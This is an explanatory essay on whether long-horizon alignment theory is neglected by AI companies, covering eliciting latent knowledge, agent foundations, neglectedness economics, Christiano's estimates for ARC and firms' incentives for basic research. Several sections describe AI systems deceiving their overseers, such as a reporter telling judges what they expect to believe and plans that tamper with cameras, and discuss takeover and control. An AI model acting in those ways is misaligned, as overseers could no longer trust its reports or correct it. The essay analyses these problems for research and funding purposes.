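# The neglectedness case for long-horizon alignment theory outside AI companies

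## The argument and the research it is about

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. The term applies both to a chatbot answering a simple question and to a far more capable system running a laboratory or a company's finances, whose work no person could follow in detail. Much alignment research takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

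Some researchers argue that AI companies largely leave long-horizon alignment theory alone because it does not improve their products, and that outsiders should therefore fund it and do it. This is an argument from neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Long-horizon alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual alignment research that nobody expects to improve AI systems for years if human researchers do it alone. The definition specifies human researchers because AI systems might do the same work much faster. The label follows Vladimir_Nesov's (2025) forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, which is about work with no hope of becoming practical for decades by human effort.

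Whether the case is any good depends a great deal on what the research actually is, and "theory" covers some very different things.

### Worst-case theory

Worst-case theory is the search for alignment methods that work even if the trained model is as unhelpful or deceptive as it could be. Its best-known problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

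Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when a false report would look just as good to its judges. For example, suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. The system contains a predictor that takes a proposed sequence of actions and produces the video the vault's camera will show afterwards. People rate such videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. But some sequences of actions end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a tampered camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, and this is the knowledge ELK aims to elicit.

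An obvious first attempt is to add a second output, a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that its answers remain truthful on hard ones. Christiano and his co-authors point out that two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two always agree on the easy cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If people mislabelled a few cases, training would even favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. On a hard case, where a fake diamond would fool a person watching the video, the simulator reports that the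 diamond is real.

ARC works on this through a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a coherent, though not necessarily likely, situation in which it would fail. Suppose the builder proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself, so that the labels contain facts the onlookers missed. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick a human could devise. That reporter fits the new labels perfectly but still misses a trick that no human could understand. Soon after the report came out, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that the group could describe a failure of this kind for every training method it had thought of.

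Christiano and colleagues held methods to this harsh standard because they feared that methods which rely on people catching an AI system's tricks could break down soon after the system surpassed people, with little warning. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because a researcher can test an idea against a toy example in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure, and he put roughly even odds on no big theoretical insight turning up at all. Even after a success on paper, he expected the applied work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theory. That applied work makes the research long-horizon. In 2021 the ELK team hoped for significant progress on the problem within a year, but a solution on paper is still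 a long way from a safer product.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the attempt to define agency, goals, optimization and rational choice precisely enough to reason about very capable agents. It is further from today's systems than ELK is.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence. The world is bigger than she is, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and her own decision is a fact about that world. In the usual mathematics of rational choice, an agent lists its possible actions, works out what each would lead to, and takes the best. This method suits Alexei, but it can fail for an agent like Emmy even when the choice is easy.

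An agent that cares only about money must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability of its taking the five is zero, and the standard formula for what it would get by taking the five gives zero divided by zero. An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. One such program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the program always takes the five, even though this rule looks foolproof. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0."

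1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. P is then true. The agent did get $5 for the five. The half about the ten is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take the ten.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this much about its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that": □(□P → P) → □P.
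5. A proof of P therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the five.

More thinking does not help the agent, because its reasoning contains no mistake. The problem is that nobody has managed to properly define "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that can reason about itself. The link to alignment is indirect, and it is easier to see in another problem from the same survey: how an agent could build a successor much more intelligent than itself and be confident that the successor will keep serving the first agent's goals. Developers of very capable AI would be in the first agent's position.

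### A theory of what training makes a network learn

Other slow work begins with neural networks themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research, and *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, states the basic difficulty. Training data fix a network's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions, including the direct translator and the human simulator, match the same data but differ on other inputs. Which one the network learns depends on "inductive biases", the leanings that come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the data and similar choices.

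In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has led safety work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at AISI, described one everyday case to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

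A good theory would predict that result before anyone ran the model. AISI notes that current explanations of such failures mostly come after the fact and could not have predicted them. Its list of open questions includes whether a few large-scale quantities could describe a training run with billions of parameters, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas, and whether researchers could then map which training conditions lead to which kind of network. One candidate quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex a trained model is. Learning theory fits the label "long-horizon" less well than agent foundations does. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026 to pursue alignment theory, expects a better understanding of training to improve the companies' methods in the near term.

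### Training on human ratings, for contrast

Empirical alignment research trains, tests or inspects existing models to find and reduce bad behaviour. Its most familiar product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind of answers they liked more likely. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful to users (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). According to AISI, most AI companies now try to keep their language models safe by fine-tuning them on human preferences.

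A company can measure an improvement to this technique on the model it is about to sell, but no comparable measurement exists for a better treatment of the five-and-ten problem. The researchers also differ on what justifies giving up on a method. The first method Christiano rejects in *My research methodology* is training on human ratings. His reason is a story much like the one about the vault, in which a capable system finds a plan that makes the cameras show something false but more attractive than any real outcome. He did not know when or whether this would happen, though he thought it fairly likely eventually. For a worst-case theorist, the story is reason enough to look for another method. An empirical researcher can keep the method, watch for the failure and repair it when it appears. This is sensible as long as someone can see the failure and it does no irreparable harm.

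Scalable oversight falls between these. It means developing methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The work is both theoretical and experimental, and the companies do some of it, so a claim that they neglect "theory" needs to be clear about which theory.

### The premises

Irving gave a recent version of the argument in the same interview. He said the companies do hardly any theory, so an organisation that does theory at scale will be making a bet that the companies are not making. The full argument has five premises.

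1. *Long-horizon alignment theory could matter greatly to whether very capable AI is safe.* This is an inference, and a forecast, since it concerns systems that nobody has built. The main objection is that the theory may come too late to use, if it works at all.
2. *Companies have little reason to do it.* This is a factual claim about incentives, though outsiders mostly have to work it out from what a company stands to gain. Against it, critics can point to theory that companies do pay for.
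3. *Few people do it.* Also factual, and the easiest to check, because one can count papers, researchers and grants. Such counts miss unpublished work.
4. *Extra work on it is therefore worth more than extra work elsewhere.* The "therefore" marks an inference from the importance of the research and the shortage of it. The standard reply is that researchers avoid the subject because it is unpromising.
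5. *Outsiders are well placed to do it.* What outsiders have in the way of talent, money and access is a matter of fact; that this makes them the right people is an inference. The objection is that they lack the companies' newest models and computing power.

The fourth premise depends on the unstated assumption that the problem is tractable, meaning that a given increase in resources would solve a worthwhile share of it. An important question on which nobody can make headway may well have few people working on it, but adding one more would achieve nothing.

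The premise about incentives explains why few people do the research, but the value of one more researcher today does not depend on that explanation. The explanation does matter for predicting whether the companies will fill the gap themselves next year, which is how Delaney and colleagues use their own analysis of incentives. It also matters for judging the research, because the shortage is evidence against it if companies looked into it and found nothing there, but not if they skipped it because they could not profit from it.

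Finally, a company underinvests in research when it does less than would be best for society, which is different from doing little. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and would bring the company $200,000, so the company doesn't do it. If the project would bring the rest of the world $5 million, skipping it is underinvestment. If it would bring the rest of the world only $100,000, skipping it is the right decision for society as a whole. An outside observer who counts papers would find none in either case. A company might also spend heavily on some kind of safety research and still spend less than would be best.

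A small effort by companies does not show that society as a whole does too little, because universities, governments and charities may already do enough, or may be able to do the work more cheaply. Delaney and colleagues, whose paper counts what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish, warn that their results alone cannot identify good funding opportunities. A funder would also have to ask how promising an approach is, whether it might do harm, and which institutions are well placed to pursue it.

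## How neglect is meant to raise the value of extra work

A funder with $1 million to give away wants to know its marginal value in each field, meaning the good done by the next unit of money or labour, as opposed to the average unit. Nobody can measure that directly for research that may take decades. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time, therefore break it into three parts that they hope are easier to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, most of which dates from 2017, uses this formula:

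good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first factor in estimating the value of extra work is the scale of the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours estimates by asking what fraction of the problem doubling the effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which equals one divided by the field's budget, because an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger proportion than a large one.

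The middle quantities cancel, so the equation is true whatever the facts are. *Against neglectedness*, a critique by a member of the movement, objects that one could equally multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford University, also calls the factorisation "mathematically trivial", but he defends it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. The equation gives no reason to prefer small fields without a further claim about tractability. If a field with twenty times the budget were also twenty times as tractable, the next dollar would do equal good in either field.

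### Logarithmic returns

The usual extra assumption is that each doubling of a field's resources, R, does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The total good done is k × ln R plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and k combines scale with tractability. The good done by one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R.

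In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derives nearly the same expression with a different argument. His version is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, z is the total spent on the problem so far, and k is tractability alone. When funding grows at a steady rate, total spending is proportional to annual spending, so annual budgets are enough to roughly compare fields that grow equally fast.

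Expected returns to research can be smooth even when years of work produce nothing until somebody finds the answer. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that researchers solve completely once they have spent some amount D, with no benefit before then. If nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten, it is about as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $100 million and $200 million. Each doubling of total spending therefore has roughly the same chance of reaching D. If researchers have spent z dollars without success, and y is the highest plausible value of D, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is 1/(z × ln(y/z)).

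Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has spent $100 million without success and that the problem might take anything up to $10 billion to solve. The next $1 million has about a 0.22% chance of solving it. If the problem might instead take up to $1 trillion, the chance is still about 0.11%, so raising the maximum cost a hundredfold only halves the value of the next grant.

Cotton-Barratt finds that a similar rule holds for a whole field if its problems range widely in difficulty, the harder ones are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery dwarfs the others. Clearing each tier of difficulty then takes about ten times as much work as clearing the last and brings a similar benefit. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) reports that data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress fit this pattern. But he expects the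 approximation to be poor near the beginning of a field, and he recommends treating a field dominated by one discovery as a single problem of unknown difficulty. That model is probably the better guide to long-horizon alignment theory, because the field is young and much of its hoped-for value lies in a few results that nobody has yet found.

### A twentyfold gap

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one field receives $20 million a year and another receives $400 million. If k is the same for both, a 1% increase in funding does equal good in each, but it costs $200,000 in the small field and $4 million in the large one. The next dollar therefore does twenty times as much good in the small field.

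This advantage shrinks as the small field gets more money. Once its budget has doubled to $40 million, its next dollar does only ten times as much good as a dollar in the large field. The full $20 million increase does about fourteen times as much good as it would in the large field, so a funder who assumed that every dollar of the grant did twenty times as much good would overstate its value by about 40%.

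If k is twenty times lower in the small field, the advantage is gone from the start. k could be that much lower because solving the small field's problem matters only a twentieth as much, or because the problem is twenty times less tractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the second is a strong claim. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources. At a twentieth of that tractability, the chance is 0.5% per doubling, so even a thousandfold increase in effort, about ten doublings, would give only about a 5% chance of success. Few solvable problems look that unpromising in advance.

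The essay allows for exceptions when a problem has no solution or nobody has a plan of attack. The lack of a plan is one reason physicists do not work on teleportation. Cotton-Barratt's formula makes similar allowances, with one factor for the chance that a solution ever arrives and another for whether success is plausible at the present stage. Either factor can bring k close to zero. Ordinary doubts lower k much less. Christiano's 2021 estimate of roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight would turn up is a reason to halve k, which would still leave a tenfold advantage in this example.

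The twentyfold figure also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (ABlank, 2024) reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2021. On that curve, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.375. A twentyfold difference in budget produces only about a threefold difference in marginal value, which a fairly modest disadvantage in tractability would cancel.

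### Where the shortcut fails

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for someone who knows very little about a problem, but sometimes people know more. A reply to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine, which needed a critical mass of money whose rough size was clear to everyone. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease appeared, so the formula implies that the first dollars should have been extraordinarily valuable. But doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not noticeably improve the chance of developing a vaccine and delivering it to billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could.

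*Against neglectedness* raises a related difficulty about "clustered value problems", which yield almost nothing until they are completely solved. Its examples include eradicating a disease and, if any small error would be fatal, getting AI alignment right. When the payoff requires a fixed amount of work, every hour of it is necessary, and the last is worth no more than the first. The number of people already working on such a problem is therefore a poor guide to the value of adding another.

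Worst-case theory looks like a problem that yields nothing until it is solved, since ARC set out to find a training method with no known way of failing badly. Returns to work on it could still be logarithmic, because Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns for a problem of this kind. That depends on how much anyone knows about the amount of work left. If researchers had good reason to think the theory needed at least $1 billion of work, raising its budget from $20 million to $40 million would add almost no chance of success in the near term. The increase would mainly help by attracting later funders or showing whether to continue. If the answer could plausibly come at any stage, the shortcut of assuming logarithmic returns works much better.

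A field can also be too small to use extra money. Another person who replied to the tractability essay had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation working on it to fund. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page summarises a 2020 post by Saulius Šimčikas, which says that starting work on a very new cause has set-up costs, so the link between neglect and value may fail for the most neglected causes. Donny Feng, writing in April 2026, argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. If so, the next dollar may be best spent in a growing field that already has some money.

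Feng adds that AI safety may be short of qualified researchers rather than money, in which case a small budget is a poor measure of what the field needs. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. Doubling the funding without adding researchers would then raise effective resources by only 41%. It would also make each additional researcher more useful, so a field where extra money adds little can still benefit greatly from more researchers.

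How neglected the field looks also depends on where one draws its boundary. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. A funder cannot count only the few people in agent foundations and then credit them with the value of solving alignment as a whole. Work done for other reasons makes the boundary harder to draw. Löb's theorem, for example, came out of mathematical logic long before anyone used it to study artificial agents. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect work out of its usual measure of neglectedness and accounts for it under tractability instead, since doubling the direct effort solves less of a problem when most progress comes from neighbouring fields.

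### The reason for the neglect

Even where returns diminish as expected, other funders may have had good reasons to leave a cause neglected. In *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?*, sbehmer (2018) considers a world in which all donors have the same values and information. They move money towards whatever does the most good per dollar until the next dollar would do equal good in every funded cause. In that world, a cause has a small budget only because its good opportunities ran out early. Real donors are less coordinated and less well informed, but the more they know about a cause, the less we can infer from its size about the value of the next dollar. sbehmer advises looking for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact.

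One such reason is that other people care less about the result. *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), an 80,000 Hours research note by Christiano, argues that someone who values an outcome K times as much as society does should expect about K times the usual return from investing in it. If society invests until the last dollar spent on each outcome is equally worthwhile by society's values, then the last dollar spent on that outcome is worth K times as much to that person. For example, someone who cares ten times as much as others about animal suffering should find work to reduce it about ten times as effective as other investments, all else equal.

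The multiplier applies only to projects that society almost funds. In the earlier example, a project is worth $200,000 to a company and $5 million to the rest of the world, so its total value is 26 times the company's gain. If the project cost slightly more than $200,000, the company would only just reject it, and an outsider who paid for it would do about $26 of good per dollar. At the original cost of $1 million, the outsider would do $5.20 of good per dollar, which is still a good use of money but far less than the 26-fold difference suggests. Research that a company would never seriously consider could have any return, including a terrible one, so showing that companies undervalue alignment theory does not show that a particular theoretical project is worth funding.

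### Christiano's estimate for ARC

A donor can also estimate what one organisation will achieve instead of comparing fields. Christiano did this in August 2026, when he returned to run ARC, which now tries to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them against misalignment. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

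Christiano expects success to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a lot. Allowing for some smaller benefits as well, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years will lower that risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. He does not set out the steps in between, but one combination of assumptions gives the same result:

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

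Here 0.10 is Christiano's figure for the chance of success. The other two numbers are assumptions. The 0.5 means success would halve the risk of takeover. The 0.4 is the counterfactual share, the part of the benefit that depends on ARC doing the work now. The other 60% of the benefit would have arrived anyway, because other people or AI systems would have found the same methods in time.

The 20–30% chance that existing methods break down already affects how much success could cut the risk, so multiplying by it as a fourth number would count it twice. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 25% and takeover follows half the time, which contributes 12.5 percentage points of risk. Suppose the other 75% of cases carry a 10% risk because developers use workable methods badly, which adds 7.5 points and brings the total to 20%. If ARC's success removed four-fifths of the risk from breakdowns and none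 of the rest, it would halve the total risk, from 20% to 10%.

The counterfactual share is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened to the same research without ARC. Evidence about the 10% may come fairly soon, since Christiano thinks that if ARC's technical bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. The size of the cut is uncertain, but "a lot" puts some limit on how small it can be. Christiano argues for starting now because he expects that in the months or years after existing methods fail, urgent threats will take up most people's attention and AI systems will be of limited help with new conceptual work. If AI turned out to be better at such work than he expects, the counterfactual share could be 0.1, and ARC would reduce the risk by 0.5% instead of 2%. At 0.8 the reduction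 would be 4%. Christiano had just chosen to lead ARC and was recruiting for it when he published these numbers.

### The value of an independent bet

A 10% chance of success sounds poor next to methods that Christiano thinks are 70–80% likely not to break down. But a backup method is useful only when the others fail, so the number that counts is its chance of working in those cases:

chance that everything fails = chance that the existing methods fail × chance that the new one fails, given that they have

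Suppose the existing methods all fail together 25% of the time. Adding a new method that works 60% of the time, but only when an existing one also works, leaves the chance of total failure at 25%. Adding one that works just 10% of the time, but independently of the others, lowers that chance to 22.5%.

Christiano believes that most current alignment research resembles the 60% method. One large group of projects adjusts how models learn, in the hope that they will generalise well. These projects could all fail together if very capable models tend to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details of the training setup. A second group tries to catch dangerous behaviour or prevent it from succeeding, and these methods could all fail once people cannot recognise such behaviour even when someone points it out. ARC's approach is meant to work even if models do whatever training rewards.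 Its main risk is instead that finding a good explanation of a network's behaviour may be much harder than training the network.

That makes ARC's bet less correlated with the others, though not fully independent of them. If AI advances very fast, existing methods may break down early and ARC may also run out of time. If the backup in the example had a 5% chance of success in the cases where existing methods fail, instead of 10%, it would lower the chance of total failure only to 23.75%. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader said he would have grouped ARC's work with research on how models generalise. Christiano agreed that this was a fair description, but said ARC was willing to make much larger changes to get the generalisation it wants.

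Neglect is also different from independence. Ten small, underfunded projects can all fail at once if they rest on the same assumption, while a well-funded project may be the only one of its kind. A funder who wants a backup has to ask what would make each approach fail, and can't learn that by counting researchers or dollars.

Christiano himself gives the main counterargument. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work up to broadly superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, more work on those methods would help, and a backup might add little. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much a problem deserves in total from how much the next person or dollar would add. Christiano's view of the field illustrates this distinction, since he wants the large majority of alignment work to go into building scientific understanding,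 with "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods.

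## Why a company might leave this research undone

The usual explanation for the neglect of alignment theory is that companies cannot make money from it. Economists have argued since the 1950s that basic research in general has the same problem.

### Why firms underinvest in basic research

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson compared the value of research to society with its value to the firm that pays for it. If a firm can predict a project's results and capture their full value through sales, it has reason to do about as much of that research as society would want. Basic research rarely meets either condition. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of chicken cholera. They fell ill and recovered, and when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed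 healthy. Pasteur then redirected his research to find out why.

A firm with one product cannot count on having a use for the results of basic research. Nelson therefore expected such research to come mainly from firms with many kinds of products. Du Pont, for example, let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no practical aim, because it thought any breakthrough in that field would probably be useful. His work led to nylon. Delay and risk also discourage firms from doing basic research. A firm worried about the next few years gives little weight to distant profits, and one that can afford only a few projects avoids those that will probably fail.

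Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect private firms to do too little research. Research is risky, the funder can keep only part of the benefit (low appropriability), and a discovery costs the same to make however many firms use it. Once a discovery exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody pays the discoverer.

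Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagined a firm discovering through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists high heat. The firm might be able to charge people who use the metal for that purpose, but no workable patent law could make a second inventor pay for the hint that led him to test related metals. Basic research is useful mainly as a source of hints for further research, so Arrow expected firms to underinvest in it the most.

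Firms can't insure themselves against failed research, because a team that gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

### What a company would gain from an alignment theorem

Suppose a company's researchers proved that a certain way of training the "reporter" in ARC's vault story always yields the direct translator rather than the human simulator. Nobody has proved this, but worst-case theorists hope for results like it.

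A company cannot know whether research will succeed before it begins. Even Christiano's rough odds on a theoretical breakthrough may be more precise than anyone can justify. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) admits that neither he nor Arrow, in their earlier papers, fully saw the problem with putting tidy probabilities on research. In many cases, the people involved had not even imagined the path their work would take. A manager comparing theory with a new product feature would have a forecast only for the feature.

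The return would also be slow, because applying the theorem would take much more work than proving it. If the company published the proof, its rivals could read it the same day. A patent might cover one particular training procedure, but a rival who read the proof and found a slightly different method would owe the company nothing.

The company could keep the theorem secret, but then a competitor's system might cause a disaster because the competitor lacked it, and the company would suffer along with everyone else. A company that worries about disasters therefore has a reason to share the theorem, and once it does, the theorem no longer helps it win customers.

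Even a purely selfish company would undervalue the safety benefit, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theorem lowers the chance of a $10 trillion accident by one in a thousand. That is worth $10 billion to the world. If the accident would bankrupt a company worth $500 billion, the theorem is worth only $500 million to its owners. They would refuse to spend $1 billion on it, although the world would gain ten times that much.

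A company can fund some alignment theory and still underinvest in it. Nelson's 1959 paper argues that a profit-seeking firm funds basic research only until another dollar of spending would no longer pay for itself. If other people also benefit from the research, society should want more of it than the firm funds, provided that public laboratories can do it as cheaply. But this argument assumes that the company spends for profit. If its founders fund theory because they fear a catastrophe, they may already spend far more than would be profitable.

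### Competition between developers

Economists disagree about whether competition makes these problems worse. Nelson thought a monopolist could wait for a result to become useful, while a firm with close rivals needed something it could patent soon. Arrow argued that competition gives inventors a stronger incentive than monopoly does.

Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $8, and that at a price of *p* dollars customers buy 20 − *p* million units. In a competitive industry the price is $10 and customers buy 10 million units, so an inventor can charge the producers a royalty of $2 a unit and earn $20 million. Without the invention, a monopolist sells 5 million units at $15, for a profit of $25 million. With it, the monopolist sells 6 million at $14 and makes $36 million. The monopolist gains only $11 million from the invention because it was already making $25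 million.

Arrow's argument that competition gives a stronger incentive to invent than monopoly does assumes that the inventor can collect royalties. Nobody pays royalties on a published theorem, so this advantage of competition disappears for alignment theory. A company that funds theory still has less money and fewer talented staff for its next model.

The evidence from other industries is closer to Nelson's view. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) studied publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2007. Where competition from Chinese imports grew, companies tended to invest less in science and in research and development generally, but they took out more patents. The paper interprets this as a shift from creating knowledge to protecting and selling what companies already had. AI developers might react the same way to a rival with a better model,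 though the companies studied were in very different markets.

### The incentives for each kind of safety research

Delaney and colleagues applied this sort of reasoning to AI safety. They asked whether each line of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. A good reputation attracts customers and skilled staff, and incidents caused by a model damage it. The table summarises their qualitative judgements.

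| Line of research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer outputs that break the law | Large and often quick |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what a network computes internally) | Little effect on customers, but helps hiring | Could satisfy rules on explaining decisions, or hasten such rules | Indirect, possibly large |
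| Robustness to unusual inputs | Prevents embarrassing failures | Important for cars, surgery and weapons | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Supports claims of safety | Governments increasingly require them | Some lessons for building better models |
| Reducing power-seeking | Small for now | Hard to regulate directly | May make AI agents less capable |
| Honesty | More trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | Large, if it reduces false answers |
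| Safety by design | Little public attention | Governments cannot mandate a breakthrough | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | Prevents leaks of personal data | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Building deceptive models in order to study them | May alarm the public | May invite new rules and lawsuits | Little |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | Blame is hard to assign | Rules are hard to write | Valuable as AI agents spread |
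| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Mostly among experts | No relevant rules known | Makes some risky systems usable |

"Safety by design" means finding ways to build AI that are fundamentally safer than today's deep learning. Delaney and colleagues put agent foundations in this category, together with mathematical safety guarantees and AI modelled closely on the human brain. The category did poorly on all three incentives. The public pays little attention to speculative long-term work. Governments can't require a theoretical discovery the way they can require a company to run a test. As long as companies can improve their models with more computing power and existing methods, a new foundation for AI would do little for their products. The first demonstrably safe systems might also be simpler and less capable than competing ones.

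Training on human ratings, which also began as safety research, did well on all three. It made chatbots less likely to insult users or explain how to commit crimes, and got them to respond to what a user meant instead of continuing the text.

A company's choice of research therefore depends less on whether the work is "safety" or "product" research than on how soon it pays. Delaney and colleagues expected the same split within research on human feedback. They thought companies would concentrate on methods that were nearly ready and neglect ones that needed years of work, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They also expected companies to do more research on honesty, since customers want models that don't make things up. A method that got more of a model's knowledge into its answers would clearly be useful too, but they thought the existing work on eliciting latent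 knowledge would deter most companies because it was very theoretical and the field had not yet settled on a basic approach.

This analysis is an informed judgement about incentives and does not measure how managers decide. The authors deliberately left out the values of founders and staff. They noted that all three companies began partly as attempts to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between research topics. They also thought profit might matter more as the stakes rose. Their cases suggest that values make a difference. Anthropic's researchers pioneered building deceptive models for study, despite the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits and with no product benefit. Anthropic also wrote most of the interpretability papers in the sample, and the authors thought this might owe more to its history and values than to general business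 incentives.

### Why firms sometimes do basic research anyway

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm has to do its own research before it can recognise and use what others discover. On this view, a firm does basic research less for its own results than to follow quickly, as a "fast second", when a rival makes an advance.

They tested the general idea on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the mid-1970s. Where laboratory managers rated basic science as more relevant to their industry, firms spent a larger share of their sales on R&D. The relevance of applied science, which takes less effort to absorb, had no such effect. In chemicals and electrical equipment, R&D spending was also higher where knowledge leaked more easily between firms. Nelson and Arrow would predict the opposite, but the result makes sense if firms hire researchers to learn from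 the leaks. The data covered R&D as a whole, so the claim about basic research is an inference.

This gives an AI company a reason to employ a few theorists who can follow the work of groups such as ARC, but a weaker reason to run a large research programme. It also means that grants to outsiders need not discourage companies from doing theory, because a company gains more from having people who understand theory when outsiders produce more useful work. However, the incentive depends on the theory being relevant to products. Cohen and Levinthal expected the incentive to be strongest where a firm's technical progress depends on advances in basic science, as in pharmaceuticals.

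Nathan Rosenberg, another economist, asked the same question in his 1990 paper *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* According to AcaWiki's summary, he also found that firms often make basic discoveries by accident while working on practical problems. Nelson describes a similar case at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley saw that the existing theory was wrong or incomplete, and his theoretical work in response helped him win a Nobel Prize.

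An AI company could develop a theory of training in the same way if enough of its models fail as Sparrow did when it learned to write poetry. Agent foundations is less likely to benefit, because no company has yet had to solve the five-and-ten problem to fix a failing product.

Researchers also like to publish, so a company that lets them may find it easier to hire good ones. A company might fund theory for that reason alone, or because its leaders believe in it. Some AI companies do employ theorists, and OpenAI has funded outside alignment research.

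### The decline of corporate science

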